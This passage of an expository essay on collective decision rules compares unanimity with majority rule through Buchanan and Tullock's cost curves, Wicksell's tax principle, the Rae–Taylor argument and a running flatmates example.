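# Unanimity Rules in Collective Choice: Protection, Decision Costs and Paralysis

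## What a unanimity rule is and what it costs

A unanimity rule lets a group act only when every member accepts the proposal. The member states of the European Union use one for foreign policy, for admitting new members and for the Union's long-term budget. The rule protects members from decisions they oppose, because any one of them can block a proposal. It also leads to haggling, delay and sometimes no decision at all. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock weighed the protection against these drawbacks in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), and much of the later debate uses their terms.

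A small example introduces those terms. Ruth, Omar and Jen share a flat that has no washing machine. A machine would cost €600, which they would split equally. Jen does most of her laundry at her parents' house, so a machine would be worth much less to her than to the others.

| | Worth of the machine | Share of the price | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | €350 | €200 | +€150 |
| Omar | €300 | €200 | +€100 |
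| Jen | €100 | €200 | −€100 |
| Together | €750 | €600 | +€150 |

### From anyone to everyone

Whether the flat gets its machine depends on how many of the three must say yes. The political scientist Rae (1969) observed in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* that political theory had mostly considered three answers, "everyone", "most of us" and "anyone". These cover all the possibilities only in a committee of three, because a committee of n members has n possible rules. Each rule sets a different quota, k, which is the smallest number of members whose agreement carries a proposal. Majority rule sets k just above half of n, and unanimity sets k = n.

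Some quotas are below a majority. The United States Supreme Court, for example, agrees to hear a case when four of its nine justices want to. A quota that low can let two rival groups both get their way on the same issue, but Rae noted that this does the Court no harm, because taking one case does not stop it from taking another. A single body may also use different quotas for different subjects. In the Council of the European Union, 14 of the 27 member states are enough to decide procedural matters, according to *How does the Council vote?* Most legislation needs 15 states that also hold 65% of the Union's population, and subjects that governments regard as sensitive need unanimity.

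A quota of k votes out of n also determines how many members it takes to block a proposal, which is n − k + 1. Under a simple majority of 27 states, 14 have to withhold their votes. Under unanimity, where k = n, one is enough. A unanimity rule is therefore the same as a veto for each member, at least where everyone has to vote yes or no, because any member who doesn't refuse must then consent.

In the flat, a quota of one would let Omar order a €600 television that is worth €250 to him and nothing to the others. He would pay €200 of the price and gain €50 overall, while Ruth and Jen would each lose €200. With a quota of two, the washing machine passes and Jen loses €100. With a quota of three, Jen vetoes it, and the three go without a purchase worth €150 more than it costs.

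### What happens if a proposal fails

Jen's veto guarantees her only what happens when no proposal passes, which economists call the reversion point. This is often the status quo, but not always. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied local referendums on public spending, where the law sets the reversion point in advance. It may be last year's budget, or it may be zero. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal report in *The twilight of the setter?* that Oregon school districts whose voters rejected an operating levy often faced a reversion of zero or close to it before 1987, but at least the previous year's spending from 1987 to 1990.

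The same thing can happen in the flat if the landlord announces that, unless the three tenants buy a machine by Friday, he will install his own and add €250 to each tenant's rent. Jen would then lose €150 if the purchase fails and €100 if it goes ahead, so she would vote for it even though her tastes and her veto are unchanged.

A change that makes at least one member better off and none worse off is a Pareto improvement. Buying the machine with an equal split is not a Pareto improvement over buying no machine, because Jen loses. But Ruth and Omar gain enough to make up her loss. If Ruth gives Jen €70 and Omar gives her €40, Ruth ends €80 ahead, Omar €60 and Jen €10, so all three can vote yes. Such transfers are known as side payments, though Buchanan and Tullock call them compensation. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, the seventh chapter of their book, they treat unanimous consent as the test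 of a Pareto improvement, because if someone still objects after every offer, there is no sure way to show that nobody loses.

Their illustration is a factory whose smoke dirties the surrounding houses. Everyone can agree to a scheme that taxes the householders to subsidise the firm's smoke-abatement equipment. The reversion point, which applies if they don't agree, is that the factory keeps smoking, so the people who suffer from the smoke have to buy the owner's consent. Unanimous agreement is good evidence that nobody loses relative to the reversion point, but it isn't evidence that the reversion point was fair.

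### The two kinds of cost

In their sixth chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock divide the drawbacks of any quota into external costs and decision costs. External costs are the losses a member expects from group decisions taken against that member's interest, such as Jen's €100 under majority rule. They fall as the quota rises and, on Buchanan and Tullock's account, reach zero at unanimity, since nobody willingly accepts a loss that a veto would prevent. Decision costs are the time and effort needed to reach agreement, plus the value of good agreements that the group never reaches. They rise with the quota. The case for any particular quota depends on the sum of the two costs, though Rae doubted that anyone can add them on a single scale.

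Agreement can be hard to reach even when everybody stands to gain from it. Jen needs €100 to be no worse off, and Ruth and Omar would together pay up to €250 rather than go without the machine. Any sum in between leaves all three at least as well off as before, so Jen has good reason to ask for close to €250 and to understate how much she values the machine. A member who withholds consent to a beneficial agreement in order to get a larger share of it is a holdout. Ruth and Omar can hold out too. Ruth might claim that the machine is worth only €210 to her. If each of the three insists on ending up €80 ahead, their demands total €240, but the purchase yields a gain of only €150, so they don't buy the machine.

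Buchanan and Tullock argue that unanimity rewards stubborn bargaining because each voter has a monopoly on something the others need, that voter's consent. They thought agreement might become almost impossible in a sizable group. But in their eighth chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they argue that two rational traders should eventually reach an efficient bargain, though reaching it may take more effort than it is worth. Haggling only moves the gain from one person to another, so the effort spent on it is a loss to the group.

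A lower quota weakens the holdout because it makes members replaceable. Under majority rule Omar might also try to charge Ruth for his vote, but he cannot get much more than €100 because she could buy Jen's for slightly more than that. *The Costs of Decision-Making* gives the example of a zoning rule, found in some American municipalities, that let the owners of 20% of nearby property block a change of land use. A developer who needs the consent of the other 80% can ignore a few unreasonable neighbours, which is impossible when every owner must consent.

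Majority rule can also leave a group worse off. Suppose the €600 television is worth €250 each to Ruth and Omar and still nothing to Jen. Ruth and Omar outvote Jen, who loses €200, and the flat as a whole is €100 worse off. Jen's veto would have prevented this, but the same veto can stop the washing machine, and an observer who sees only that the flat bought nothing cannot tell which purchase was blocked.

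### Unanimity and consensus

The claim that external costs vanish under unanimity depends on members using their vetoes whenever a proposal would hurt them. In many bodies that are said to decide unanimously, members do not do this. In *Knowing and Navigating Decision Rules*, Mendiguren distinguishes unanimity, which requires every participant to agree affirmatively, from consensus, which is often confused with it but requires only that nobody actively objects. The founding agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets trade rules for its 166 members, provides for consensus. A WTO body decides by consensus if no member present formally objects, according to the footnote that the South Centre cites in *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026).

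The distinction is less clear in practice. The Council of the European Union votes under its unanimity rule, but the Union's treaty, as published on EUR-Lex, provides that abstentions do not prevent adoption, so a government that dislikes a measure can let it pass by abstaining.

Van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026), in *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, model a member who can support a proposal, stand aside or veto it. Taking a public stance has a cost, so mild supporters may keep quiet. An opponent compares G, the immediate gain from blocking, with βL, where L is the future cooperation lost through a veto and β is the weight the member puts on the future. When G is positive but no larger than βL, the opponent stands aside. Jen would save €100 by blocking the washing machine. If she expects to stay in the flat for two more years, and expects the lost favours and bad temper after a veto to outweigh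 the €100, she says nothing and pays her share. The record of the decision does not distinguish her from a mild supporter who kept quiet.

In the model, therefore, a proposal can pass without anyone actively supporting it, and the member least willing to give way sets the limit on what the group can adopt, however many members oppose it. If the flatmates always split costs equally and Jen has no worries about the future, she will pay at most €100 for a washing machine, so she will block any machine that costs more than €300, however much Ruth values it.

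Scholars disagree about how much veto power consensus gives each member. Krick (2017) explains in *The Myth of Effective Veto Power under the Rule of Consensus* that nobody counts votes, and that support for a decision may range from enthusiasm to mere willingness not to obstruct it. She argues that the veto is generally ineffective, because persistent objectors suffer socially and because most such groups can fall back on a majority vote that the objector would lose. The WTO looks like an exception. Its agreement provides for voting when consensus fails, but Krick acknowledges that members in effect never use the provision. Van den Bossche writes in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* that any WTO member has a veto, and gives examples of blocked agreements that extend into 2025. The protection a member gets from consensus therefore depends not only on the formal right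 to object but also on the consequences of objecting and on whether the others can vote anyway.

### A committee as a single agent

For some purposes it is more useful to treat the flat as one chooser with its own preferences than as three people. A composite agent is a system whose choices result from several parts with different aims, and the parts are its subagents. A committee is an obvious example. John Wentworth, who writes on the theory of agents, suggests in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that financial markets and human minds may also be composite agents.

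A utility function is the usual way to describe what a single chooser wants. It gives each option a number, with higher numbers for the options the chooser prefers. This works only if the preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent will swap one for the other and back again as long as the swaps are free.

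A committee whose members each hold a veto behaves differently. Suppose the landlord now supplies one appliance and will exchange it for free if all three tenants agree, with no payments between them. Ruth and Omar like a washer-dryer best, then a washing machine, then a dishwasher. Jen likes the dishwasher best, then the washer-dryer, then the washing machine. Ruth would veto replacing the washing machine with the dishwasher, and Jen would veto the reverse, so whichever of the two the flat has, the tenants won't exchange it for the other.

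The flat has incomplete preferences, meaning that it leaves some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), a sequel in which Wentworth and a co-author revise the earlier argument, uses pizza toppings to show why such a gap differs from indifference. In the flat's case, indifference would require giving the dishwasher the same number as both the washing machine and the washer-dryer, because the flat will not trade between the dishwasher and either of them. The washing machine and the washer-dryer would then have equal numbers, but all three tenants prefer the washer-dryer, so no assignment of numbers fits.

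This is not obviously foolish. A chooser who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for each exchange and end up with the option it started with and less money. Nobody can exploit the flat this way, because every exchange it accepts suits all three tenants, and no series of such exchanges leads back to the start. Wentworth also argued the converse, that a committee with a unanimity rule can reproduce any preferences over a finite set of options if they contain no such cycles. The size of the smallest committee that can do so is called the order dimension of the preferences. Here it is two, because Omar ranks the appliances exactly as Ruth does, so his veto adds nothing to hers.

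The flatmates can miss out on an improvement because they have no way of reaching it. They might get from the washing machine to the washer-dryer by way of the dishwasher, but Ruth would veto the first exchange and Jen the second. Writers on unanimity disagree about how much groups lose by waiting for everyone to agree, and whether the loss drives them to give up the veto. Buchanan and Tullock thought the wait worthwhile where a decision could do a member severe harm, but not for much of ordinary government. *Why Not Subagents?* makes the stronger claim that subagents that keep their vetoes are passing up gains they could all share, so they have an incentive to contract with one another until the group behaves like a single utility maximizer. But Ruth, Omar and Jen would have to agree on that contract unanimously, and any of them could hold out for better terms.

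## The case for unanimity: protection weighed against decision costs

The economic case for unanimity began as an argument about taxes. In *A New Principle of Just Taxation* (1896), the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that parliaments vote on each item of spending together with the taxes that would pay for it, and adopt the package only if everyone, or nearly everyone, agreed.

### Consent as a test of public spending

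As Thomas (2023) explains in *Knut Wicksell*, Wicksell reasoned that if a project is worth more than it costs, there is in theory always a way to divide the cost so that everybody gains and can vote for it. If no division wins everyone's consent, he took that as proof that the project isn't worth the money, and he thought no other proof was possible. A planner deciding on citizens' behalf would need to know what the project is worth to each of them. According to Filoso (2026) in *The Impossible Unanimity*, Wicksell's main complaint against the public finance of his day was that it assumed planners had this knowledge.

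The flat example shows why the tax and the spending have to be decided together. Suppose a dishwasher costs €540 and is worth €500 to Ruth but only €80 each to Omar and Jen. With an equal split, each would pay €180, so Omar and Jen would outvote Ruth two to one. If Ruth pays €400 and the others pay €70 each, all three gain and the purchase passes unanimously. Buchanan and Tullock credit Wicksell with observing that some spending that would fail to win even a majority under the usual taxes could pass almost unanimously under taxes designed for it.

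Wicksell expected his unanimity rule to enlarge the state. He thought that much of the opposition to useful public services came from people afraid of paying more than their share, and would fade once they could refuse to do so. Thomas notes that Buchanan, Wicksell's best-known follower, did not share this expectation.

Wicksell wanted taxation to be just. Nobody in a shop has to pay more for something than it is worth to them, and he wanted the same to hold for taxes. But he thought consent could make taxation just only if property was justly distributed to begin with, and he favoured heavy inheritance taxes to bring that about. As Filoso points out, the rich would veto such taxes, so a unanimity rule cannot create the fair starting point it needs. Critics of the rule also object that inaction harms people too.

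### Why Wicksell stopped short of full unanimity

In *The Demand and Supply of Public Goods*, Buchanan explains what unanimity achieves and why Wicksell relaxed it. He imagines a community of 1,000 people that could build a facility for $5,000. The facility would be worth $10 to each person, or $10,000 in all. If contributions are voluntary, each person does best to pay nothing, because one contribution hardly affects whether the facility gets built. Everyone reasons this way, so the community never builds it.

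A unanimity rule removes this temptation. If the proposal is to charge everyone $5, a person who votes against it cannot expect the others to pay anyway. The facility fails, and the objector loses a net gain of $5 along with everyone else. However, the objector may hope for a better offer. Buchanan thought most people in a large group would vote for a fair proposal, since they could hardly expect to influence the next one. But a single person who thinks otherwise can block it, and he concluded that strict unanimity would allow few decisions, if any.

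Wicksell therefore settled for approximate unanimity. Buchanan thinks he meant about five-sixths of the members, while Filoso lists fractions from five-eighths to seven-eighths. Under a five-sixths rule in a group of 1,000, 834 votes pass the proposal and 167 block it. A lone holdout gains nothing by refusing, so each person may as well vote for any offer that is better than going without. Buchanan suggests that the same proposal might fail under unanimity yet receive every vote under the five-sixths rule. On his reading, Wicksell relaxed the rule to change how people vote rather than to overrule a stubborn minority.

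The drawback is weaker protection, because the 834 could vote to make the other 166 pay the whole bill, about $30 each for something worth $10 to each of them. According to Thomas, Wicksell's list of the sources of injustice included both accidental parliamentary majorities and minorities that use a veto to obstruct.

Some modern constitutions contain part of his scheme. Sixteen American states require a supermajority to raise taxes, two-thirds in California and three-quarters in Arkansas, but Filoso observes that the requirement applies only to revenue. Because legislators there can vote on a tax without voting on the spending it would fund, a defeated tax increase doesn't show that the spending wasn't worthwhile.

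### The two cost curves

Buchanan and Tullock kept Wicksell's benchmark but asked which quota a self-interested person would choose before knowing what the group would vote on. They answered by plotting the two kinds of cost against the quota.

The curve for external costs starts at a quota of one. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town where any resident can order repairs to the street outside their house, and the town pays for them out of property tax. Each resident bears only a small part of the cost of their own repairs, so they all order too many, and everyone pays for everyone else's. If the rule required a second resident's agreement, fewer orders would go through. The curve falls as the quota rises and reaches zero at unanimity.

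Decision costs rise fastest near unanimity. Consider a committee of ten in which one member demands excessive concessions in return for agreeing. With a quota of seven, the other nine can form 36 groups large enough to pass a decision. With a quota of eight, they can form nine. With a quota of nine, they can form only one, which needs all of them, so any of the nine could hold out as well. With a quota of ten, no decision can pass without that member, and every other member has the same power to block it.

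In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock argue that six people who must all agree will bargain harder than members of a group of ten that needs any six to agree, because the larger group has four others available as substitutes. They based the shape of the decision-cost curve on these incentives and on everyday experience of committees. Later researchers tested it in laboratories.

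### Finding the best quota

The best quota minimizes the sum of the two costs. For example, suppose a typical member of the committee of ten expects external costs of (10 − k)² euros a year and decision costs of 0.5k² euros a year, where k is the quota. These formulas are invented, but they have the right general shape.

| Quota (k) | External costs | Decision costs | Total | Total if external costs quadruple |
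|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 0.5 | 81.5 | 324.5 |
| 5 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 112.5 |
| 6 | 16 | 18 | 34 | 82 |
| 7 | 9 | 24.5 | **33.5** | 60.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 32 | 36 | 48 |
| 9 | 1 | 40.5 | 41.5 | **44.5** |
| 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The total cost is lowest at a quota of seven. Unanimity eliminates external costs but raises the total to €50, because the last three consents save only €9 in external costs and add €25.50 in decision costs. If the group's decisions could do four times as much harm, the best quota would rise to nine. Unanimity would become the cheapest rule only if external costs were more than nine and a half times as high. If decision costs rose steeply near unanimity, as Buchanan and Tullock expected, unanimity would be even harder to justify.

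A member also has to ask whether the group should decide the matter at all. Suppose that leaving it to private choice would cost the member €40 a year. In the original example, group decisions are then worthwhile with a quota of five to eight, but not with unanimity. When external costs are quadrupled, no quota brings the total below €40, so the member prefers private choice. Buchanan and Tullock complained that scholars tended to treat state action as though everyone had consented to it. They argued that whether an activity belongs with the state depends partly on the rule by which the state will run it.

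Other arrangements can provide some of the protection of a high quota. Buchanan and Tullock mention user charges and laws that apply to everyone alike. If Ruth, Omar and Jen paid for the washing machine by the wash, Jen would lose little by being outvoted, so she would have less need for a veto.

### Property rights and the shape of the curves

A single vote can do much more damage when it concerns property. A change in the law might take away someone's house or business, and this threat remains serious under any rule that lets others outvote the owner. Buchanan and Tullock therefore drew a different external-cost curve for decisions that alter established rights. It stays high over most of its length and drops sharply only near unanimity. They thought a rational person would accept heavy decision costs in return for such protection, and might prefer no collective action to any rule far short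 of unanimity. Western countries had abolished many constitutional limits on economic intervention over the previous three decades, and Buchanan and Tullock concluded that some new restraint might be desirable.

The best quota depends on the shape of the external cost curve, as the ten-member committee shows. If external costs are 100 − k² instead of (10 − k)², they still fall from 100 at k = 0 to zero at k = 10, but a quota of seven leaves €51 of expected harm instead of €9. With decision costs unchanged, the total is 100 − 0.5k², which keeps falling as the quota rises. Unanimity is now the best rule, although its total cost is €50 under both formulas.

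The usual diagram has a single lowest point in the middle because the total-cost curve is assumed to be convex, or bowl-shaped. The curve has this shape if each additional consent saves less external cost than the one before and adds more decision cost, but Nguyen argues in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2024) that neither has to be true. The property case breaks the first assumption. The second fails if each agreement makes the next easier to get, so that the ninth member is easier to persuade than the fifth. When both assumptions are reversed, the total cost is lowest at one end of the curve, so only the two ends need comparing.

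Nguyen equates the lower end, a quota of zero, with private choice. This doesn't quite match the original theory, in which the low end of the curve is a rule that lets anyone act in the group's name, and private choice has a separate cost. His example of the upper end, the near-unanimous votes of Communist parties, is also doubtful because members risked their careers by dissenting. They may have had a vote but had no usable veto, so the example shows unanimous results rather than a unanimity rule.

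His last case is the most difficult for the theory. If external costs are 50 − 0.5k² and decision costs are 0.5k², the total is €50 at every quota. The group then can't rank the rules by total cost, so it has to use some other standard or bargain over which rule to adopt.

### Size, similarity and the option of leaving

The height of the curves depends on the group as well as the subject. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock compare a country of 100 voters with one of 1,000. A majority requires 51 people to agree in the first and 501 in the second, so decision costs are higher in the larger country, while the harm a citizen expects from a given decision may be about the same. They infer that the smaller country will hand more activities to the state and will generally use higher quotas for the activities that both countries hand over. In the committee example, halving the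 decision costs raises the best quota from seven to eight.

This gave Buchanan and Tullock a reason to favour small units of government, but only up to a point, because a decision in one town can affect people in the next. A family's choices about schooling, for example, matter most to its neighbours, less to the rest of the city and a little to people on the other side of the country. Buchanan and Tullock would enlarge the unit as long as the harm from excluding outsiders exceeds the extra cost of including them in the decision.

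Small units also make it easier to leave. If Jen could move to a similar flat at a cost of €60, being outvoted on the washing machine would cost her at most €60, rather than the €100 she would lose by staying. The option of leaving also limits bargaining, since people who could find easier flatmates have less reason to spend weeks persuading stubborn ones. Decentralisation can therefore lower both curves.

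Similarity among members has opposing effects on the best quota. Members of a homogeneous group know one another's tastes and bargain less stubbornly, which makes a high quota more practical, but they also have less to fear from one another and so less need of it. Members of a divided group want vetoes because they fear for their lives and property, but vetoes would make their bargaining too costly. If division doubled both costs in the committee of ten, the best quota would still be seven, but the total would be €67, well above the €40 cost of private choice. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that divided societies should decide fewer things collectively. They thought that many activities Sweden could sensibly give to the state belonged in private hands in India, Switzerland or the United States.

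### Agreeing to be outvoted

Choosing a quota is itself a group decision, so it needs a rule, and choosing that rule needs another. Buchanan and Tullock stop the regress by assuming unanimity at the first, constitutional stage, where the members settle how they will make later decisions. They expect agreement to be easier there because nobody yet knows which votes they will win. They compare the members to players who discuss the rules of a game before it starts. No player can tell which rule will help them in a particular round, so each has reason to look for rules that make a good game for the average player.

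In the committee of ten, each member expects to lose €33.50 a year with a quota of seven and €50 with a veto, so all ten can vote to give up their vetoes. If the others later outvote a member, that member loses and the decision is not a Pareto improvement, but the member accepted the rule because they expected it to save them more in haggling than it would cost them in defeats. Brennan (2012), in *Politics-as-exchange and The Calculus of Consent*, calls unanimity "self-effacing" because people who hold a veto use it to approve a rule that takes it away.

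The argument depends on their uncertainty. Jen already knows that she does her laundry at her parents' house, so she has no reason to accept majority rule for washing machines today. She might have accepted it when the three signed the lease, if any of them could have turned out to be the one with little laundry. Buchanan and Tullock admit that their analysis has little relevance to a society sharply divided by class, race or religion, where one predictable coalition already has the upper hand. Its members know they will usually win, so they have no selfish reason to give the others an equal say. Even without such a division, Buchanan and Tullock say in *The Rule of Unanimity* only that a lower quota may win unanimous approval, because sharp differences between individuals could prevent it.

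Brennan also questions whether the two costs should be added together, since members take on decision costs voluntarily but the group imposes external costs on them. Someone who cares only about the total gain can add them, but someone who shares Wicksell's concern with justice may think that a euro taken by vote is worse than a euro's worth of time spent in a meeting. Giving external costs more weight for this reason moves the best quota towards unanimity. In the committee of ten, a member who weights external costs four times as heavily as decision costs will want a quota of nine.

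Others would give up the veto even at the constitutional stage. *Viktor Vanberg's comment*, part of a 2013 debate about Buchanan's ideas, argues that the founders of a club or a firm know that its constitution will need amending, and that they have the same practical reasons to allow amendments without unanimous consent. A member who dislikes an amendment can still resign, which Vanberg regards as what remains of the veto. He acknowledges that resigning offers less protection in a state, where most people are members by birth and may have nowhere better to go.

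Buchanan and Tullock did not treat simple majority as special. They saw little reason to prefer a quota of 51% to one of 49% unless one of the cost curves bends sharply at the halfway mark, and they left it to defenders of majority rule to show that such a bend exists.

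## The case for majority rule: the Rae–Taylor argument

Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about the halfway mark, but seven years later Rae gave a reason for choosing it. He imagined a committee member called Ego, who has to pick a quota without knowing what proposals will come up or which side Ego will take on them. Ego wants to agree with the committee's decisions as often as possible.

The committee can disappoint Ego by adopting a proposal that Ego opposes or by rejecting one that Ego supports. Buchanan and Tullock treated the first as an external cost, but in their scheme a good proposal fails only because bargaining is difficult. Rae gave both disappointments equal weight, and he counted the second even if the vote took no time. He concluded that majority rule minimizes their combined frequency. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved that no other quota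 does better if members vote independently, although a quota of exactly half does equally well in a committee with an even number of members.

### Why majority rule matches more votes

Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, give a shorter proof. If a committee of five splits three to two, a decision for the larger side satisfies three members instead of two. Majority rule is the only quota that satisfies the larger side in every possible pattern of votes, so it satisfies the most members in total across those patterns. If the members are in symmetrical positions, each can expect an equal share of that total, so majority rule is also best for each of them. This proof is based on the results of each rule, whereas May's theorem of 1952 derives majority rule from formal requirements such as treating both options alike.

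The size of the advantage is easy to work out if each of n members is equally likely to favour or oppose a proposal, independently of the others. Ego's vote settles the outcome when exactly k − 1 of the others vote yes, because the proposal then passes if Ego says yes and fails if Ego says no. In all other cases the others have already settled it, and Ego agrees with the result half the time. The chance of a match is therefore one half, plus half the chance that Ego's vote settles the outcome. The other members can vote in 2^(n−1) equally likely patterns, and C(n−1, k−1) of these contain exactly k − 1 yes votes, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This gives

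chance of a match = 1/2 + C(n−1, k−1) / 2^n

The fraction is largest under majority rule, when k − 1 is half of n − 1. The second column of the table shows the result for a committee of five. The other two columns repeat the calculation for members who favour most changes and for members who oppose most.

| Quota (n = 5) | 50% chance of favouring a change | 90% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
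| 1 | 0.531 | 0.900 | 0.690 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.900 | 0.887 |
| 3 (majority) | **0.688** | **0.902** | **0.902** |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.887 | 0.900 |
| 5 (unanimity) | 0.531 | 0.690 | 0.900 |

Under unanimity, voters who are equally likely to support or oppose a proposal never have to accept a change they oppose, but they see a proposal they support fail in 47% of votes. Under majority rule, they have to accept a change they oppose in about 16% of votes and see a proposal they support fail in about another 16%.

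The difference between majority rule and unanimity is greatest in a committee of five and shrinks as the group grows, because one vote among many rarely decides the outcome. With 101 members, the chance that the outcome matches a given member's vote is about 0.54 under majority rule and almost exactly 0.50 under unanimity. This difference is small for any one member, but it means that majority rule satisfies about four more members per vote on average.

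When members favour 90% of changes, unanimity does badly because at least one of the five objects to 41% of the proposals. When they oppose 90% of changes, majority rule is still slightly better than unanimity, although one might expect people who dislike most changes to want a high quota. Barbera and Jackson explain this result with an even more extreme case, in which each member has only a 1% chance of supporting a change. The quota matters only if some members do support one. If three of the five support it, any given member is more likely to be one of the three than one of the two. The same reasoning applies to every possible split, so a member will always want the larger side to win.

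### When losers lose more than winners gain

Rae assumed that every member cares equally about every vote. He recognised that a conservative might mind an unwanted change more than the failure of a wanted one, and in that case majority rule may no longer be best.

Suppose each opponent of a change loses L times what each supporter gains. If there are n members and the number of supporters is a, the gains outweigh the losses when a is greater than L(n − a), so the share in favour must exceed L/(1 + L). That threshold is a half when L is 1, two-thirds when L is 2 and three-quarters when L is 3. Unanimity is the right quota only if a single opponent loses more than everyone else gains combined, which requires L to be greater than n − 1.

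In the flat, L must be more than 2 to justify a veto. The television would have gained Ruth and Omar €50 each and cost Jen €200, so L was 4 and a veto was the right protection. With the washing machine, Jen would have lost €100 while the others gained €125 on average, so L was only 0.8 and majority rule gave the better result. In larger groups, the loss must be much greater relative to the others' gains to justify a veto. Among the 27 European Union states, an outvoted state would have to lose more than 26 times what each of the others gained.

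In *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority*, Engelmann, Grüner and colleagues (2017) derive the same threshold and point out that it does not depend on how likely a loss is. In one of their cases, each of five people has a two-thirds chance of gaining €2 from a project and a one-third chance of losing €5. Three winners would gain €6 in total while two losers lost €10, but four winners would gain €8 while one loser lost €5, so the project should need four votes to pass. If losses became more likely, more people would vote no, and the quota would not have to rise.

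They then asked 130 people in Nuremberg to choose quotas for groups of five in 21 situations of this kind, before anyone knew their own gain or loss. The participants chose higher quotas when the possible losses were larger, but did not raise them far enough. Where the best rule was to require unanimity for a change, participants chose unanimity 48% of the time, and their average quota was 3.9. They also chose higher quotas when losses became more likely, although the likelihood of losses did not affect which rule was best. *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms*, a later version of the study, nevertheless concludes that the chosen quotas would secure more of the available gains than a fixed majority rule. In a 2023 version, Engelmann and colleagues put the share secured at 63%.

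Dislike of risk can raise L above what the sums of money suggest. Suppose three people have to divide €90. Under majority rule, two of them might take €45 each and leave the third with nothing, so someone who doesn't know who will be left out expects €30 on average. If unanimity leads to an equal split, everyone gets €30 for certain. Parisi and Klick (2001), in *The Disunity of Unanimity*, argue that people who dislike risk would choose unanimity in such a case because it guarantees them a share. In their example, the group only divides a fixed sum, so a veto cannot block anything that would make the group richer.

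Large electorates may not need a higher quota to take account of strong feelings. According to *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, when voting is voluntary and takes some effort, people with more at stake are more likely to vote. In large elections, this is enough for majority rule to choose the option with the greater total benefit, and no higher quota does so. The effect depends on differences in turnout, so it is absent in a committee where everyone votes.

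### Members who vote alike

Taylor's proof assumes that members vote independently, but the shorter proof does not. If everyone has the same amount at stake, satisfying the larger side produces the most matches between members' votes and the outcome, even when members tend to vote alike.

Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, study majority rule when stakes also differ. In their model, neither option is more popular in advance. Majority rule is still best if members' preferences are independent, or if a strong preference in one member makes a similar preference in the others more likely. For example, a military threat may make everybody keener on defence spending. Majority rule can stop being best when people in the minority tend to care more.

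In a simplified version of their example, three neighbours must choose between keeping a lawn and replacing it with a playground. A coin toss determines which option is likely to be more popular. Each neighbour then has a 90% chance of preferring that option by €1 and a 10% chance of preferring the other by €3. When they split two to one, there is a 90% chance that the neighbour in the minority has the strong preference. The majority's choice then gives two people €1 each and costs the third €3. In the other 10% of splits, it gives two people €3 each and costs the third €1. On average, the majority's choice is worth 40 cents less to the group than the minority's.

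A unanimity rule would keep the lawn after any split. The lawn is the minority's choice half the time, so before any vote all three neighbours can expect to do better under unanimity than under majority rule. This agrees with the threshold above, by which unanimity is the better rule for three people when the minority's average stake is more than twice that of each majority member. Here a minority of one has €2.80 at stake on average and each member of the majority has €1.20, a ratio of 2.3.

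The argument depends more on Ego not knowing their own position than on members voting independently. Suppose that a committee of five is split between a party of three and a party of two. Each party votes as a bloc and is equally likely to vote yes or no. Under majority rule, the larger party gets its way every time and the smaller one half the time. Under unanimity, either party can block a proposal, so the outcome matches each party's view 75% of the time. The average member still does better under majority rule, at 80%, so someone who did not know their party should choose it, although a member of the smaller party would prefer unanimity.

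Majority rule can also create such blocs among people who started out alike. As Rae pointed out, three of five independent voters can hold a private vote before each meeting and then all support whatever most of them want. Each of the three then gets their way in 75% of votes, up from 69%, while the two outsiders fall to 50%. The outsiders can try to tempt one of the three into a new pact, so the same people need not always lose. Changing sides is much harder when the blocs follow religion or language.

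Unanimity does not remove factions either. A faction that benefits from the status quo can use its veto to keep that advantage, and Rae did not think that only majority rule allowed factions to exploit others.

### Compensating the losers

Buchanan and Tullock argued that unanimity would be the best rule if reaching agreement cost nothing. Guttman (1998) reconsidered their case in *Unanimity and majority rule*. Whether the objection to it succeeds depends on whether the losers from a change are compensated. Without compensation, a unanimity rule prevents every harmful change but also blocks many useful ones. The reply is that the winners can pay the losers, as Ruth and Omar could pay Jen to accept the washing machine, so a veto would not block any worthwhile change.

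This reply also weakens the case for unanimity, because if payments are free to arrange, members can use them under majority rule too. Ruth and Omar each stand to gain €50 from outvoting Jen on the television, so she could pay each of them €60 to drop the idea and lose €120 instead of €200. The flat ends up without the television under either rule, and only the payments differ. *The Disunity of Unanimity* (2003), the published version of Parisi and Klick's paper, makes the general point that the voting rule does not affect the final outcome if side payments are possible and bargaining is free. When bargaining is costly, a unanimity rule can defeat a measure that every member favours in principle.

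The choice of rule still affects who has to pay. Under majority rule, Jen must buy protection that she would have had for free with a veto.

The comparison also depends on how proposals are made. Dougherty and Edward (2005), in *A Nonequilibrium Analysis of Unanimity Rule, Majority Rule, and Pareto*, compare how often the two rules reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning one that allows no Pareto improvement. In their analysis, members choose a point on a line, such as a level of spending, and nobody designs proposals strategically to win votes. Majority rule almost always does better when proposals are random, and at least as well when members propose what they would like best. Models with strategic proposals usually favour unanimity. The case for unanimity therefore relies on somebody finding an offer that suits everyone and on having the money to pay for it.

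### Three or more options

A separate argument for majority rule applies to questions that have a right answer. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that if jurors judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority of the jury is more likely to be right than any one juror, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains. If five jurors are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. But Condorcet also found a serious problem with majority rule that arises only when there are three or more options.

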